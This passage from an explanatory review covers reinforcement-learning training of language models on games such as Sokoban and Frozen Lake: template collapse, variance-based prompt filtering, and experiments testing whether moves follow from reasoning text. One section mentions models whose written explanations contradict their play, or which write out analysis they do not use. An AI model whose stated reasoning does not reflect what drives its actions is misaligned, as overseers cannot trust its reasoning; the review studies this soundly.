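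3. The KL and entropy terms don't depend on the scores, so they keep their usual size.
4. These terms then dominate the update, and the reasoning drifts towards text that is fluent and varied but fits any position.

The first two steps follow from a bound on the gradient. If the advantage is the score minus its average, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert \le C\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)},$$

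where $g_{\text{task}}$ is the part of the gradient that comes from the scores, $R$ is a rollout's score and $C$ depends on how sensitive the text's probability is to the parameters. If the variance falls to a hundredth of its former value, the bound falls to a tenth.

The researchers sorted prompts into six equal groups by score variance and measured the gradients in each group. The gradient from the scores grew steadily with score variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat.

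The bound doesn't apply directly to GRPO, because dividing the advantages by the standard deviation cancels the square root. *RAGEN-2* notes this limitation in an appendix and shows there that the noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance.

The fourth step is the least certain. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its reference version, whose reasoning may depend strongly on the position. Another appendix proves that a policy close enough to the reference has almost the same mutual information, so a strong KL penalty should preserve this dependence. In the paper's training curves, estimated mutual information stayed stable in runs that used KL or entropy regularisation as a remedy, and fell in the run without any remedy. The gradient measurements show which prompts give a strong training signal, but they don't show what makes the reasoning more templated.

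### Training on high-variance or low-variance prompts

In a more direct experiment, the researchers divided the prompts at each step into quarters by score variance. They trained four 3-billion-parameter models on Sokoban, each using only one quarter.

| Prompts used | Success (%) | Mutual-information estimate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1 | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
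| Third quarter | 10.7 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0 | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Mutual information falls steadily from the top row to the bottom. *RAGEN-2* describes success the same way, but success rises slightly in the last row. The clear difference is between the top two rows and the bottom two.

This is good evidence that score variance affects what the model learns, but the quarters also contain different puzzles. High variance in Sokoban usually means that the model solves a puzzle in some attempts and fails in others, so the puzzle is useful for training regardless of the KL and entropy terms. Repeating the low-variance runs without those terms would test the proposed cause. Tattersall's multiplication experiment suggests that removing them could matter, because dropping the KL term from zero-variance groups raised accuracy, but it did not measure the reasoning text.

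### How well mutual information predicts success

Across runs with different KL, entropy and filtering settings, the best measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the success rate, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. Mutual information is therefore the better indicator, but it accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in rank. Some of the correlation may also come from the choice of runs, because stronger filtering raised both mutual information and success.

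Success rate and retrieval accuracy can diverge widely in individual runs. In one set of Sokoban experiments, the unfiltered model solved 17 percent of the puzzles and had a retrieval accuracy of 54 percent. The most successful filtered model solved 45 percent, but its retrieval accuracy was 36 percent. Another model, trained on prompts selected by the length of the answers, had the highest retrieval accuracy, at 91 percent, but solved 16 percent of the puzzles and later collapsed.

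Text length also affects the finer measure. The mixture of prompts always includes the true one, so the difference per token can't exceed $(\log P)/|Z|$, where $|Z|$ is the number of tokens. Halving the length doubles this limit, so runs with shorter reasoning could score higher without depending more on the position, unless the paper's later rescaling cancels the effect. Retrieval accuracy has no such limit and is easier to compare between runs.

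*RAGEN-2* treats shrinking reasoning as another sign of template collapse, since answers got shorter in all eight of the training runs it examined. But one of these was a Sokoban run with filtering, the method that best preserved mutual information. Shorter text may just be more efficient, like the compressed reasoning in the two-position example, so length alone doesn't show whether the reasoning still depends on the game position.

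### Filtering prompts by score variance

To address this, *RAGEN-2* trains only on the prompts whose scores vary most. It ranks the prompts in each batch by score variance and keeps the top ones until they account for 90 percent of the summed variance. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the sum is 13 and the threshold is 11.7, so it keeps the first four, which add up to 12. Unlike DAPO's dynamic sampling, it also drops prompts with small non-zero variances and doesn't sample replacements.

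The table shows the highest success rate, in percent, that Qwen2.5-3B reached during training without and with filtering. Only 2 percent of moves in Frozen Lake slipped in an unintended direction here, far fewer than in *RAGEN*.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 |

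Filtering raised GRPO's score by 9.0 points on Sokoban and lowered it by 3.0 on Frozen Lake. With 512 test positions, sampling error could explain the loss but not the gain. On two mathematics tasks, filtering added 1.2 and 2.2 points. The paper reports an average gain of 3.7 points over the four tasks, but the individual changes average 2.4.

Filtering also made each training step 26 to 41 percent faster in another set of Sokoban runs, because it left fewer rollouts to compute gradients for. Most tests used models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO still gained 4.9 points on Sokoban, from 42.4 percent, but lost 0.6 points on Frozen Lake.

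In a second Frozen Lake experiment with GRPO, filtering lowered success by 5.0 points. The researchers attribute this to the prompts all having similar variances, so that filtering discarded useful data almost at random. They suggest dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean before deciding whether to filter. This ratio was 0.33 in this experiment, and 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban experiments where filtering helped. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold, although the ratio can be calculated from a single batch of rollouts.

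### When the ice gets more slippery

Filtering uses score variance as a sign that some decisions were better than others, but luck also raises the variance, and the filter can't separate the two causes.

*RAGEN-2* varied how often the ice in Frozen Lake overrides the player's move. As the randomness increased, the mutual-information estimate fell steadily, and success fell both with and without filtering. Filtering clearly helped up to 50 percent randomness but gave no advantage at 80 to 100 percent, probably because luck then caused most of the variance.

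*RAGEN-2* also gives an upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio of a group's gradient, $\sqrt{G}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}/\sigma$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance due to luck. This limit can't identify the groups where luck dominates, because $\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)$ includes $\sigma^2$. The limit therefore never falls below $\sqrt{G}$, even when the scores are pure luck.

This filter suits Sokoban because the game involves no luck. In poker, it would tend to select situations where the cards determine the result. Giving every rollout in a group the same random events, as Sakib did with tool failures, should make score variance better reflect decision quality in such games.

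### Whether the move follows from the text

Reasoning may depend closely on the position without determining the move, as with the chess models whose explanations contradicted their play. The retrieval test does not involve the move, so testing this requires an experiment that changes the reasoning text and checks whether the move changes too.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) swapped reasoning between pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. With the original reasoning, the agent moved the file in 4 cases when it was locked and 37 when it was unlocked. After the swap, it moved the file in 39 cases when it was locked and 4 when it was unlocked. The agent followed the reasoning even when the history contradicted it, which agrees with what Okcu and colleagues found in their grid world.

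In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a plan matter by having 27 models play four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. They analysed 9,696 reasoning texts from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, using GPT-5 to convert each text into a tree of the moves and replies the model had considered. A model's win rate depended on how many first moves it considered. After accounting for this, the researchers found that how far ahead a model looked made no measurable difference to its win rate.

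They then deleted parts of the reasoning and had three of the models choose a move again. The table shows how often the move changed, as a range across the three models.

| Text removed | Moves changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0–2.1 |
| Final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2 |
| Final decision and the longest analysis of another move | 0.0–1.2 |
| Final decision and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5–4.5 |

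The analysis of the chosen move clearly influences the decision, but the predicted replies and counter-replies seem to add almost nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out long lines of play without using them. But the remaining paragraphs may already contain the result of the deeper analysis. If a model works out a line and then writes "this move wins", deleting the line leaves its conclusion in place. Chen and colleagues did not train the models on this game, so the experiment can't show whether GRPO makes deep analysis more or less useful.

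### Rewarding accurate reasoning

A program that runs a game stores the true position, so it can help check what a model writes about that position. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this information to provide the kind of score that *RAGEN* had called for. They trained a 3-billion-parameter image-reading model on five tasks, including picture versions of Sokoban and Frozen Lake. The model had to describe the current state, choose an action and predict the next state.

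This format alone led to an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for free reasoning and 0.28 for no reasoning. The large benefit of reasoning contrasts with the results for the text version of Sokoban in *RAGEN*, perhaps because a model that reads images has to work out where everything is. The researchers then had a language model compare each description and prediction with the true states, and rewarded the trained model for accuracy. The average rose to 0.82, but they also changed how training assigns credit to turns, so the reward may explain only part of the gain. They trained with PPO, and GRPO might respond differently.

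A model that reasons soundly in training can still switch to a worse method on harder problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, used GRPO with DAPO's changes to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a task outside games. Given a function's code and an output, the model had to find several inputs that produce that output. On new functions of familiar difficulty, it got about 90 percent right and worked backwards through the code in 85 percent of its answers. On three harder sets of problems, it used this method in fewer than half of its answers. In most of the others, it guessed whole inputs one after another, often until it reached the length limit. On the hardest set, accuracy fell to 6 percent.

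Such guesses would probably still pass a retrieval test, because they contain details of the problem. Pang and Wang improved the model's reasoning by changing the training problems while still scoring it on correct answers. When half of the problems used functions with only one input for each output, the model worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder sets, and its accuracy there rose substantially.
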